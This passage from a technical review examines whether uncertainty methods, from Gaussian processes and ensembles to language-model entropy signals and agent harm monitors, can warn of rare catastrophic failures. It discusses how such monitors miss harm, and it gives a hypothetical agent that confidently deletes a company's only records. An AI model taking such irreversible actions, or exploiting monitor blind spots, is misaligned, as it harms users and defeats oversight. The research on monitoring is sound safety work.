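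In a deterministic simulation, each input either causes a failure or doesn't, so the predicted failure probability p(x) reflects only epistemic uncertainty. It can be used to flag individual inputs, and its average over the inputs expected in use estimates the failure rate.

Both uses depend on the safety margin, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold. With a margin of five, the model gives a failure probability of Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million. The table shows how the failure probability changes if the model's error estimates are slightly wrong, and how often its 95% intervals would then contain the true value.

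| True distribution of the errors | Failure probability | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, as the model assumes | 3 in 10 million | 95% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.25 times larger | 3 in 100,000 | 88% |
| Student t with four degrees of freedom, same variance | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |

The larger standard deviation shrinks the margin from five standard deviations to four, which makes failure about 100 times more likely. A tester could at least notice this error, since a few hundred test points are enough to tell 88% coverage from 95%.

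The Student t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails. Failure is more than 3,000 times as likely under it as under the normal, yet the 95% intervals still cover 94.98% of outcomes. A tester who checked only those intervals would need millions of points to find the problem. The 99% intervals are more informative, because they would miss 2.2% of outcomes instead of 1%. But even a tester who knew the tails were too light would not know how heavy to make them at five standard deviations.

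### How wrong the intervals are in practice

An error of this size in the standard deviation is realistic. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, fitted Gaussian processes to six standard test functions, using 20 observations per input dimension, and checked the predictions at 4,000 new points. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time on the Goldstein–Price function, the same as in the second row above, and between 91% and 95% of the time on four others. On the sixth function, Branin, they contained it 100% of the time because they were too wide.

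The assumption that prediction errors are normally distributed is also doubtful. Pion and Vazquez point out that the function being predicted is fixed, so the errors form a distribution only when a tester samples many inputs. That distribution need not be normal, and they found that it generally departs from normal most in the tails.

Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, tested the tails more directly. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each of three spatial processes, with 100 observations scattered over a disc, and predicted the value at the centre. One process was Gaussian, as the model assumed, one used log-normal noise, and one used an extreme value distribution. For each data set, the model gave upper limits that the outcome should exceed 10%, 5% or 1% of the time.

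| Stated chance of exceeding the limit | Gaussian process is correct | Log-normal noise | Extreme value process | Extreme value process, after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 13.8% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 6.7% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

For the extreme value process, outcomes exceeded the 10% limit about 1.4 times as often as they should have, and the 1% limit five times as often. The relative error will probably keep growing for limits rarer than 1%, though 1,000 data sets are too few to show it. These errors occurred even though the target was in the middle of the data, where a Gaussian process should do best.

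More data won't necessarily help. Pion and Vazquez cite a 2021 proof by Hadji and Szabó about Gaussian processes with squared-exponential kernels whose length-scale is fitted to the data. For a large class of true functions, the chance that the model's region of plausible functions contains the true function falls to zero as data accumulate. Widening the region can restore coverage, but only under extra assumptions about how regular the true function is.

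### Recalibration

The simplest way to correct a Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates is to multiply every standard deviation by a constant chosen on held-out data. In *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023) use a more flexible method. They keep the original model's mean but compute the quantiles from a second set of kernel settings, chosen so that the right share of held-out points falls below each quantile and the intervals stay narrow.

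The tests covered seven public data sets, with 100 repetitions each. On Boston, one of the smaller sets, the method cut a calibration error based on squared gaps from 0.041 to 0.003, and the average width of the 95% intervals from 7.4 to 0.76. Rescaling the standard deviations reduced the calibration error just as much but left the intervals 1.4 wide on average. The original model was far too cautious on Boston, so a miscalibrated model can be underconfident as well as overconfident.

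These results concern the middle of the distribution. Capone and colleagues checked 21 evenly spaced probability levels, which leaves out almost everything beyond the 95th percentile. They also prove that each stated probability is within 1/(N + 1) of the true one, where N is the number of held-out points. With 1,000 held-out points, the guarantee allows a failure with a stated probability of one in a million to have a true probability of one in 1,000.

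Pion and Vazquez compared two other kinds of repair. Both refit the model with each observation left out in turn and record how many standard deviations the prediction missed by. The conformal version builds its intervals from the ranks of these errors, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time on all six functions, but the intervals become infinitely wide when the permitted error rate is too small for the number of observations.

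The Bayesian version fits a distribution to the errors, with one parameter for their spread and one for the weight of the tails. Its 95% intervals had coverage of 93% to 97% when Pion and Vazquez chose the parameters cautiously. Coverage on Goldstein–Price fell to 90% when they instead chose the parameters for the best overall calibration. The British wind forecasts showed the same conflict between overall and tail calibration.

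The Bayesian version gives a finite answer at any probability level, but at extreme levels that answer depends on the fitted tail. The fitted family includes the normal distribution and the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. For the same variance, the chance of an error above five standard deviations is 3 in 10 million under the normal and about 4 in 10,000 under the Laplace. The Goldstein–Price experiments had 40 observations, and 40 errors give very little evidence about which tail is right. Pion and Vazquez suggest adapting the method to target the upper tail, but they don't test this.

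Wu and Martin retune the model by raising its density to a power η. For a normal distribution, this divides the variance by η, so a power below one widens the distribution. They choose η by simulating new data sets from resampled errors and checking how often outcomes exceed the limit. The retuned 99% limits had coverage of 98.5% to 99.4% across the three processes. But the best η generally depends on the level, so a value tuned at 99% may not work at 99.9999%. A sample of 100 resampled errors also contains almost no information about the 99.9999% level.

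### An interval for the failure rate

Sorokin and Rao use the uncertainty at each input to put an interval around the overall failure rate. They first classify an input as failing if p(x) is at least one half. The chance that this classification is wrong is the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x). If P̂ is the share of inputs classified as failing and E is the average chance of a wrong classification, then the true failure rate lies within

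P̂ ± E / α

with probability at least 1 − α. If the model classifies 1% of inputs as failing and E is 0.0001, the 95% interval (α = 0.05) runs from 0.8% to 1.2%.

In every test with a known answer, the interval contained the true rate, and the actual error was usually at most a tenth of what the interval allowed for. But these tests had one to six input dimensions and true failure rates between 0.74% and 50%, so none involved a very rare failure. Sorokin and Rao also warn that the results depend heavily on the kernel and its settings.

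The guarantee holds only if the simulation behaves like a random draw from the Gaussian process. Suppose the model classifies every input as safe, each with a margin of five standard deviations. The upper end of the 95% interval is then about 6 in a million. If the standard deviations should have been 1.25 times larger, the upper end would be about 6 in 10,000, and with the Student t errors it would be about 2%. The interval therefore doesn't protect against a wrong model, which is the main risk when no failures have been observed.

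### Where the method works: structural reliability

Structural engineers have used Gaussian processes to estimate small failure probabilities for more than 15 years. They typically have a detailed simulation of a structure and a known probability distribution over its uncertain inputs, such as loads and material strengths. A limit-state function g(x) gives the remaining margin for inputs x, and the structure fails when g(x) is zero or less.

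Running the simulation on random inputs could estimate the probability of failure, but it takes too long. Sorokin and Rao give the example of a one-in-1,000 failure in a ten-minute simulation. Estimating its probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 runs, or two years of computing. Renganathan and Booth aim to use only hundreds of runs.

*Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The engineer runs a few dozen simulations spread across the input space and fits a Gaussian process to the results. The fitted model takes little compute to run, so the engineer can use it to estimate the failure probability from a very large number of random inputs. If the estimate hasn't converged, the engineer uses a rule to pick the next input to simulate and repeats the cycle.

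One popular method, active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation (AK-MCS), picks the input with the smallest value of

U(x) = |m(x)| / σ(x)

A small U means that the model's prediction of whether the input is safe or fails is uncertain. The evaluations of g therefore concentrate near the failure boundary, where they are most useful, because the failure probability depends only on the sign of g. Moustapha and colleagues tested 39 strategies of this general kind on 20 problems, in more than 12,000 analyses. They found that surrogate models such as Gaussian processes work best when combined with sampling methods designed for rare failures.

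The uncertainty estimate can be less accurate here than in the five-standard-deviation example, because it is mainly used to rank inputs by how useful a simulation would be, and each new run corrects the model where its uncertainty was high. Some methods also calculate the final failure probability from real simulation runs. They sample likely failures more often and then reweight the results, so a poor Gaussian process makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the sampling can reach every failure region.

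Moustapha and colleagues warn that when failures are very rare, the initial pool of candidate inputs may not contain any. Renganathan and Booth similarly criticise an earlier method because it can miss isolated failure regions if the first simulations aren't varied enough. Their own method keeps drawing some samples from the whole input distribution, so it would eventually find every failure region, but it might not do so within a budget of a few hundred runs.

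### What the engineers have that AI developers lack

The success in structural engineering depends on four conditions, and AI agents meet most of them poorly.

Engineers can estimate how often a bridge will face a given load. An AI developer has records of past use, but new users, new tools and deliberate attacks keep changing the distribution of inputs.

Covering an input space takes many more points as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with ten points along each dimension has 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six. Choosing points adaptively requires far fewer, but Moustapha and colleagues still left out of their benchmark problems with hundreds of dimensions, which need special treatment. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) tackles such problems by first reducing the number of dimensions. A numerical representation of a prompt often has thousands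 of dimensions, and it isn't clear that a handful of them would predict catastrophic actions.

The kernel assumes that the response is smooth, meaning that similar inputs give similar outputs. This is reasonable for a beam, which bends slightly more under slightly more load. It can fail for an AI agent, because changing one word in an instruction can completely change what the agent does.

Developers can query a language model much as engineers query a structural simulator, by running it on any prompt they like, in a sandbox if necessary. But each run of a structural simulation also shows how close the structure came to failing, even when the result is safe. A harmless response from a language model usually comes with no such measure, so a developer would have to find a measurable quantity that rises steadily as the model gets closer to a catastrophic action, and then show that it keeps doing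 so in cases nobody has observed.

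## Are ensembles and Bayesian neural networks reliable about rare events?

Neural networks can handle inputs as complicated as a prompt, which ordinary Gaussian processes struggle with. But many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and an ordinary network uses only one of them. Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles estimate uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several. The more closely these predictions agree, the more likely it is that the training data determine the answer. This often works well on ordinary inputs but is much less reliable for rare failures, because the comparison may include too few networks, or all of them may make the same mistake.

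### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over the weights w. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior, p(w | D), in which weights that explain the data well get more probability. The prediction for an input x is an average over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

If 1% of the posterior probability is on weights that predict failure with certainty, and the other 99% is on weights that predict no chance of failure, integrating over the posterior gives a failure probability of 1%.

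Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, since it covers every possible combination of weights. Gillis and Trappenberg review the usual approximations:

| Method | What stands in for the posterior | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | A simple distribution, often a separate normal for each weight, fitted to be as close to the posterior as possible | Usually covers only one group of similar solutions |
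| Monte Carlo dropout | Copies of one trained network, each with a random selection of its units switched off | The share of units switched off also sets the size of the uncertainty |
| Laplace approximation | A normal distribution centred on the trained weights, wider in directions where changing them hardly worsens the fit | Describes one solution, and often only the network's last layer |
| Long sampling runs | A random walk through the possible weights that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability | Very expensive |

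The sampling runs would give the right answer if they could continue forever. Some runs in the largest such experiment needed more than 60 million passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, according to *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers later questioned whether even those runs had explored the whole posterior.

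Variational inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation need less computation, but they have a more worrying problem for rare failures. Good settings of a network's weights form many separate regions, called modes, with poor settings between them, and these methods usually describe the area around only one mode. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that variational networks therefore systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty. If only the networks in another mode predict a failure, a method that describes one mode will give no warning of it.

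### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble reaches several modes by brute force. The developer trains M networks from different random starting weights and averages their predictions:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x)

The members' predictions also allow the total uncertainty to be split in two. When the ensemble predicts a number, each member gives a mean and a variance, and

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

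Suppose five ensemble members predict means of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, each with a variance of 4. The average variance is 4 and the variance of the means is 2, so the total variance is 6. People usually read the average variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means as epistemic uncertainty.

For classification, entropy replaces variance as the measure of uncertainty. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and disagreement is that total minus the average entropy of the members. If every member assigns failure a 50% probability, the total is one bit and the disagreement is zero. If half the members assign failure a 100% probability and the other half assign it 0%, the total is still one bit, but all of it is disagreement.

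Researchers long regarded ensembles as a practical trick with no Bayesian justification. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, proved that they can be read as a form of empirical Bayes, in which the prior is learned from the data. Variational inference with a learned prior π and an approximate posterior q maximises

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ π)

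The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises any difference between q and π. If the prior can take any form, it can equal q, which removes the penalty. The best q then puts all its probability on the weights that fit the data best. An ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is one such solution.

The theorem helps to justify ensembles, but it gives little reason to trust them about rare failures. A single best-fitting network solves the same problem equally well, so the theorem can't be used to determine how much the ensemble's members should disagree. The learned prior also gives zero probability to every network outside the ensemble, including any that fit the data almost as well and predict a catastrophe.

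### Ten members are too few

Suppose that 1% of the plausible networks predict with certainty that an action will fail, and the other 99% assign failure zero probability. The correct average is a failure probability of 1%. But if an ensemble consists of ten networks drawn independently, the probability that none of them predicts failure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the ensemble then reports zero. About 9% of the time, exactly one member predicts failure and the ensemble reports 10%. The estimate is correct on average across ensembles, but each ensemble's estimate is either zero or at least ten times the correct value.

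Ensembles typically have five members. If one plausible network in 100 predicts a given failure, a developer would need about 300 members for a 95% chance of including at least one that predicts it. If only one in 1,000 does, the number rises to about 3,000.

In practice, members output probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so an ensemble of ten can report a risk of one in a million. The result depends heavily on the member with the highest estimate. If nine members estimate one in a million and the tenth estimates one in 1,000, the average is about one in 10,000; without the tenth, it would be one in a million. Such tail estimates can vary considerably, as they did across the 100 wind-speed networks that differed only in their random training.

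A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the spread between its members. With ten members drawn from a normal distribution, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about 23%. If this spread makes up most of the total uncertainty, an error of that size can change the estimated probability of an event five standard deviations away about a hundredfold, as in the Gaussian process example.

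A developer can sample thousands of networks from a Bayesian neural network's approximate posterior with little extra compute. This solves the problem of having too few draws, but only for networks that the approximation covers. A thousand samples from around one mode may vary less than ten networks trained separately.

### Members can share a mistake

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't help with an error they all make. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 0.75 and an individual part with variance 0.25. The members disagree only because of their individual parts, so in a large ensemble the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.5. Averaging the predictions cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared part, so the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.87.

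Suppose an ensemble's errors are normally distributed, but their standard deviation is about 1.7 times what the ensemble reports. If failure lies five reported standard deviations from the prediction, the ensemble gives it a probability of about 3 in 10 million, while the true probability is about 2 in 1,000. Adding members would make the reported standard deviation more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

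Ensemble members are likely to share errors, because they usually have the same training data, architecture and training method. If the data contain no examples of a certain failure, no member can learn from one. The same concern applies to ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training.

### Performance on shifted data

Early evidence for ensembles was encouraging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017, and in 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods under distribution shift and found that ensembles generally did better than dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the gold standard that emerged from this and other benchmarks, but they report later qualifications. For example, the apparent advantage of ensembles shrinks once their members are properly calibrated, and common measures exaggerate the gains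 unless researchers control for calibration.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) also made it less clear that disagreement was responsible for the gains. The study tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The shifted test sets included newly collected images and images with added blur or fog. As expected, the members disagreed more on shifted images. But they were also less confident individually, and among images on which the members had similar average confidence, disagreement was nearly the same on shifted and ordinary data.

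The same study compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network. The two scored almost equally well and tended to improve on the same images. This suggests that disagreement between members adds less information to an alarm than people hoped. If every member is confident about a dangerous input, we have no particular reason to expect them to disagree about it.

Jordahn and colleagues tested combining the two approaches by making each ensemble member a Bayesian neural network. They used two image collections, a set of film reviews and a set of molecules. They trained each type of network 30 times, applied three Bayesian approximations to the trained networks, and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members.

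A single Bayesian network usually scored better than a single plain one. With about ten or more members, plain ensembles mostly matched or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training data. The Bayesian ensembles remained slightly better at detecting unfamiliar data, but often scored worse on familiar data. The number of samples taken from the Bayesian networks didn't explain the difference, because performance had levelled off by 200 samples.

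In further tests on the image collections, shrinking the Bayesian uncertainty around each ensemble member nearly always improved the average score. A developer who tunes an ensemble by its average score could remove uncertainty that matters only for unusual inputs. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that average scores can't reliably identify a wrong tail, so the developer couldn't tell from the score whether removing that uncertainty was a mistake. None of these benchmarks tested whether a stated one-in-a-million probability was accurate.

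### Networks that barely disagree

The clearest recent evidence of ensembles failing to disagree comes from graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as the atoms in a molecule or the sensors on a road network. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles on eight data sets. One task was to predict traffic speeds at places without a measurement. Lower is better in both columns:

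| Method | Logarithmic score | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant forecast but had a much worse logarithmic score, because it was badly overconfident. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose where the speed was known. The Gaussian process became less certain away from the measurements, as it should. Traffic speed varies smoothly along roads, which suits a Gaussian process particularly well.

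The traffic result was unusually bad. Ensembles generally beat the constant forecast elsewhere, but their gains over a single network were small. They raised the likelihood of the correct answers by less than 1% in classification and typically by about 5% when predicting numbers, compared with about 20% in well-known studies of image models. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results as ensembles of five.

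To find out where the gains came from, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On two of the three data sets where they tried this, the score hardly changed, so most of the benefit came from slightly more accurate predictions and little from better uncertainty estimates. Even on shifted data, where errors grew, the gain in likelihood stayed below 3%.

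The members weren't copies of one another. Averaging their weights into one network generally made it worse than a single member, which suggests that the weights differed even though the predictions were nearly the same. The researchers explain the agreement partly by how graph networks work. Each prediction draws on neighbouring items, so predictions tend to change gradually across the graph. The members also agree at the training points because they all fit the same data. If they fit those points exactly, then

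total disagreement ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ limits how sharply, on average, the members' predictions change between neighbours, and E_min is the least change needed to fit the data. A larger λ means that the remaining points are better connected to the training points. When the predictions are smooth and the remaining points are well connected to the training points, the members can disagree only slightly.

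This limit does not depend on whether the true function is smooth. If the function has a spike between two training points, every member can miss it and the ensemble's uncertainty estimate can still be low, much like that of the Gaussian process with a narrow failure region between its observations.

Language models work differently from these graph networks, but there are reasons to expect similar problems. Gillis and Trappenberg cite 2025 work by Kirsch which found that disagreement between members can also collapse in large models, so that an ensemble behaves as if it had far fewer members. Training several large language models from scratch is also very expensive. The members of cheaper ensembles share most of their weights, and researchers found that the members of one popular design, BatchEnsemble, gave nearly identical predictions.

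### Where the training data run out

Uncertainty estimates far from any data are easier to judge when the true probabilities are known. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) created artificial data with two input dimensions and two overlapping classes, so that they could calculate the true probability of each class at every point. They compared four neural-network methods with two others that allow more direct Bayesian inference, using training sets of 250 to 10,000 examples.

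All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where data were plentiful, within about 20 or 30 units of the centre. The researchers then tested points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units from the centre. The table gives the usual results on the two main data sets.

| Method | Probability of one class, far from the data | Stated uncertainty there |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network ensemble | About 1 | About 0 |
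| Ensemble trained to encourage disagreement | About 1 | About 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 1 | About 0 |
| Evidential network, which outputs its own uncertainty | About 1, or noisy around 0.9 | Mostly about 0 |
| Gaussian process | About 0.5 | High |
| Dirichlet process mixture, which models the data's density | Near 0.5, rising towards 1 with more data | High |

The likely cause is an error that the networks share. These networks used rectified linear units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Far enough from the data, the output of such a network changes along a straight line, so its score for one class keeps growing and the probability approaches zero or one. This happens in every member of an ensemble, and if the same class scores highest in all of them, the ensemble's uncertainty approaches zero. In one case the members' predictions diverged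 instead, and the ensemble's uncertainty was noisy but no longer zero.

Switching to a component with bounded output helped only sometimes. Some other settings also produced more uncertainty far from the ordinary data, but mostly in networks that had learned that data badly.

Confident predictions are sometimes right. On one data set, the networks' predictions almost perfectly matched the true probabilities in the sparse outer part of the test data, while the Gaussian process's predictions stayed too close to 0.5. But the networks had very little data there to justify their certainty, and they did well because their way of extrapolating happened to suit that problem.

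In a third data set, the two classes were identical, so the right probability was 0.5 everywhere. The ensembles' and dropout's predictions far from the data now varied widely with the direction and the training settings. The Gaussian process stayed near 0.5, but as the amount of data grew, its fitted output variance fell almost to zero, and so did its uncertainty at every distance. Only the mixture model gave both the right probability and high uncertainty far from the data.

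Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three data sets and six methods. Language models have different architectures and may not extrapolate in the same way. Still, the test shows that separately trained networks can agree even where they lack data.

### Ensembles can also be too cautious

Ensembles can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In *Beyond Car Sharing*, Lobato, Achir and Viana (2026) forecast how much computing power passing vehicles could offer to 45 mobile base stations in Beijing one second later. The 95% intervals contained the true value 98.1% of the time for a deep ensemble and 99.0% of the time for Monte Carlo dropout. A Bayesian neural network came closest to 95%, at 95.7%, and the dropout intervals were about 3.5 times as wide as its intervals.

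The Bayesian network did well partly because the researchers had tuned it for the 95% interval. Averaged over intervals from 50% to 95%, its coverage was off by 13 percentage points, compared with 18 for the ensemble and 20 for dropout. Its coverage was off by as much as 24 points at some of the lower quantiles, which the system used to avoid promising too much computing power. For the most variable stations, increasing the number of samples from 25 to 1,000 cut the spread in 95% coverage from 14.3 points to 1.9.

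Averaging can make an ensemble too cautious. Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble can't be more confident than its members are on average. Suppose ten members choose between two labels, each with 90% confidence, and nine pick the same one. The ensemble's average confidence in that label is 82%. If the majority vote is right more than 90% of the time, as often happens when errors are partly independent, the ensemble is underconfident even though every member may be calibrated. Wu and Gales therefore recommend calibrating the ensemble's final prediction.

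Averaging could be useful for an alarm. If one member of ten gives an action a 50% chance of catastrophe, the ensemble must give it at least 5%, even if the other nine give it 0%. That would stand out when the usual estimate is one in a million. But a wide 95% interval doesn't guarantee enough probability on more extreme outcomes, as the earlier example with Student t errors showed. Averaging also can't produce a warning if every member gives catastrophe a negligible probability.

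### Using disagreement to find extreme events

Disagreement has been more successful as a guide to where to look. Pickering, Guth and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators*, used ensembles to search simulations of pandemics, giant ocean waves and stress on ships. The ensemble predicts the outcome for many possible inputs, and the method picks the input with the largest value of

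a(x) = w(x) · σ²(x)

where σ²(x) is the variance between the members' predictions and w(x) is a danger score. The danger score is the probability density of the input divided by the estimated density of its predicted outcome. It is high when a fairly likely input leads to an unusual outcome. The researchers simulate the chosen input, retrain the ensemble and repeat, much as structural engineers do with Gaussian processes.

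The pandemic search started with three simulations and reproduced the distribution of infections, including its tail, after about 50 more. For the giant waves, Pickering and colleagues report cutting the number of samples from about 10 million to hundreds, though the hardest version, with 20 input dimensions, used up to 5,000. That version worked about equally well whether or not the first simulations contained extremes. The method also did better than a Gaussian process, especially as the number of dimensions grew.

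These results show that an ensemble can help find extreme events it has never seen, but they provide little evidence about whether its probabilities are right. Ensembles of two members worked best, and two predictions can't give a reliable estimate of variance. Larger ensembles gave more consistent results without finding extremes any faster. As in structural reliability, the search mainly needs a rough ranking. Disagreement alone also did worse than disagreement combined with the danger score, and in the 20-dimensional problem its results got worse as the data grew.

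The researchers say their method has no firm guarantees and could fail in unforeseen cases. It also needs a numerical outcome, such as wave height, to decide which events are unusual.

Another drawback of the danger score for AI systems is that it gives little weight to unlikely inputs. In the pandemic example, the search therefore ignored one region with very high infections. That saves effort when inputs occur naturally, but users of a language model may look for exactly the unusual prompts that make it misbehave. A search weighted by how often prompts occur in ordinary use would tend to avoid those prompts.

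## Can an uncertainty signal warn of a harmful action before it happens?

A language model can give a very high probability to a harmful action. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the model gives a probability of 99.9% to a command that deletes the only copy of a company's records. The command would be disastrous, but the model's probabilities show almost no uncertainty. They may show more uncertainty about whether to start a harmless email with "Dear" or "Hello".

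An alarm has to estimate P(harm | context, action), the probability that an action will cause harm in its context, whereas a language model computes P(action | context), the probability that it will choose that action. These probabilities can be related. *Safety Instincts* (2025) found that models trained for safety were more certain of their words when refusing a harmful request than when producing harmful content, across a range of models and attacks. But this signal probably depends on the model having learned to refuse such requests, and the request in the disk-space example is an innocent one that the model has no reason to refuse.

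### Signals from the model's own output

The cheapest signals come from the probabilities a model gives to tokens, which are words or parts of words. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens v:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability. Developers usually average it over a response. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also uses the probability of the top token and the margin between the top two. All these signals measure uncertainty about the wording. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that both confident nonsense and an honest "I don't know" have low entropy.

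A model can also be sure of each word but unsure of its overall answer, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) explains. Semantic entropy is meant to detect this. The developer asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), two answers belong to the same group if a second model gives more than a 50% probability that each implies the other. With five answers, semantic entropy ranges from 0 bits if they all agree to 2.32 bits if they all differ. If three agree and the other two each say something different, it is 1.37 bits.

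A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat confidently. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, while classifiers that use the model's internal activations scored 0.77 to 0.92.

Sampling is even less useful for rare behaviour. If an agent takes a catastrophic action in one run out of 1,000, five samples have a 0.5% chance of including it, and taking thousands of samples before every action is impractical.

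### Agents that take many steps

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents can make costly bookings, change databases and issue commands that nobody can undo. A warning therefore has to come before the action. Agents' early mistakes also affect later steps, and *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its current output was not enough to identify failures in long runs.

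Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, had an agent answer 300 questions by searching for information. At each step, the agent estimated the probability that its final answer would be right. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.56 for a prediction based only on the step number. The agent was underconfident at first and overconfident later, with an average estimate 17 percentage points below the actual success rate at step one and 32 points above it at step six.

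The errors had opposite signs, so pooling all the steps partly cancelled them out. Recalibration cut the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the worst error at a single step was still 0.26. The model was from 2024, so these numbers may not apply to current agents. Even so, an overall calibration score could hide overconfidence late in a run, when the agent may be about to do something irreversible.

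In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether uncertainty shows when to intervene. They computed 14 uncertainty signals for 1,864 agent runs. Together the signals identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. They then went back to every step except the last, tried four kinds of correction, and let the agent continue to the end, which produced about 82,000 alternative runs.

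No signal reliably found the step where a correction would help. The best one was P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own output being true, but its ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of one kind of correction. P(True) was also among the weakest signals for identifying failed runs. Corrections at random steps made successful runs worse on average.

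Li and colleagues trained a monitor on the measured effects of corrections. It raised task scores by 7.8 points on average and beat earlier uncertainty-based methods in 11 of 12 settings. This suggests training an alarm directly on the outcome that matters. The agents failed at ordinary tasks often enough to provide such training data, but catastrophes are too rare to provide it.

### Training a separate predictor

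A developer who has examples of harmful and harmless actions can train a model to predict harm. The developer can estimate this predictor's epistemic uncertainty by, for example, fine-tuning several copies of a language model on the examples, or putting a probability distribution over the last layer of a trained network. Gillis and Trappenberg list a last-layer method from 2020 that corrects some networks' overconfidence on inputs far from their training data. Full ensembles usually do better, but they take a lot of compute for large language models. An ensemble also has to be trained on labels of harm to measure uncertainty about harm, because one trained to predict the next word measures only uncertainty about words, however many members it has.

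Predictors can learn things about a model that are hard to see by reading its output. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran a reasoning model ten times on each question. They then trained a copy of the model to predict, from one run, how often other runs would give the same answer. It predicted this better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from reading the same run, with less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute. But ten runs per question are too few to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs from one that never occurs.

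Other predictors score harm directly. *DreamGuard* (2026) predicts how an agent's proposed action would change its situation, estimates the immediate and accumulated risk, and then allows, holds or blocks the action. *ExpGuard* (2026) screens the past experiences that an agent stores and reuses, because corrupted ones can lead it to act harmfully later. It caught 69% to 76% of the risky experiences with a 10% false alarm rate, 13 to 22 percentage points more than the best competing method.

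*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compared seven methods for flagging risky tool calls. The tests used GPT-4o, an older model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for an agent to follow. The paper's own method missed 4% of risky calls and flagged 37% of harmless ones. Another method, Sentinel, missed 5% of risky calls and flagged 90% of harmless ones.

An accurate warning also has to lead to a better action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) therefore treats a warning's accuracy separately from what the agent does next.

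### Detecting unusual inputs

An alarm can also flag inputs unlike the training data, and building one requires no examples of harm. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) presents SPADE, a detector of this kind for image classifiers, and uses extreme value theory to set its threshold.

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers before it chooses a label. SPADE measures the distance from this list to those of training images with the same label. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard family for values beyond a high threshold, to the unusually large distances within the training set. The classifier rejects a new image, giving no label, if the image's distance is too far into the fitted tail. For example, if 5% of ordinary images exceed the threshold and the classifier rejects those in the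 last 2% of the fitted tail, it would reject about 0.1% of ordinary images.

Because ordinary inputs are plentiful, a developer could use this method to set a very low false alarm rate. But the fitted tail can't show what share of dangerous inputs the alarm would catch.

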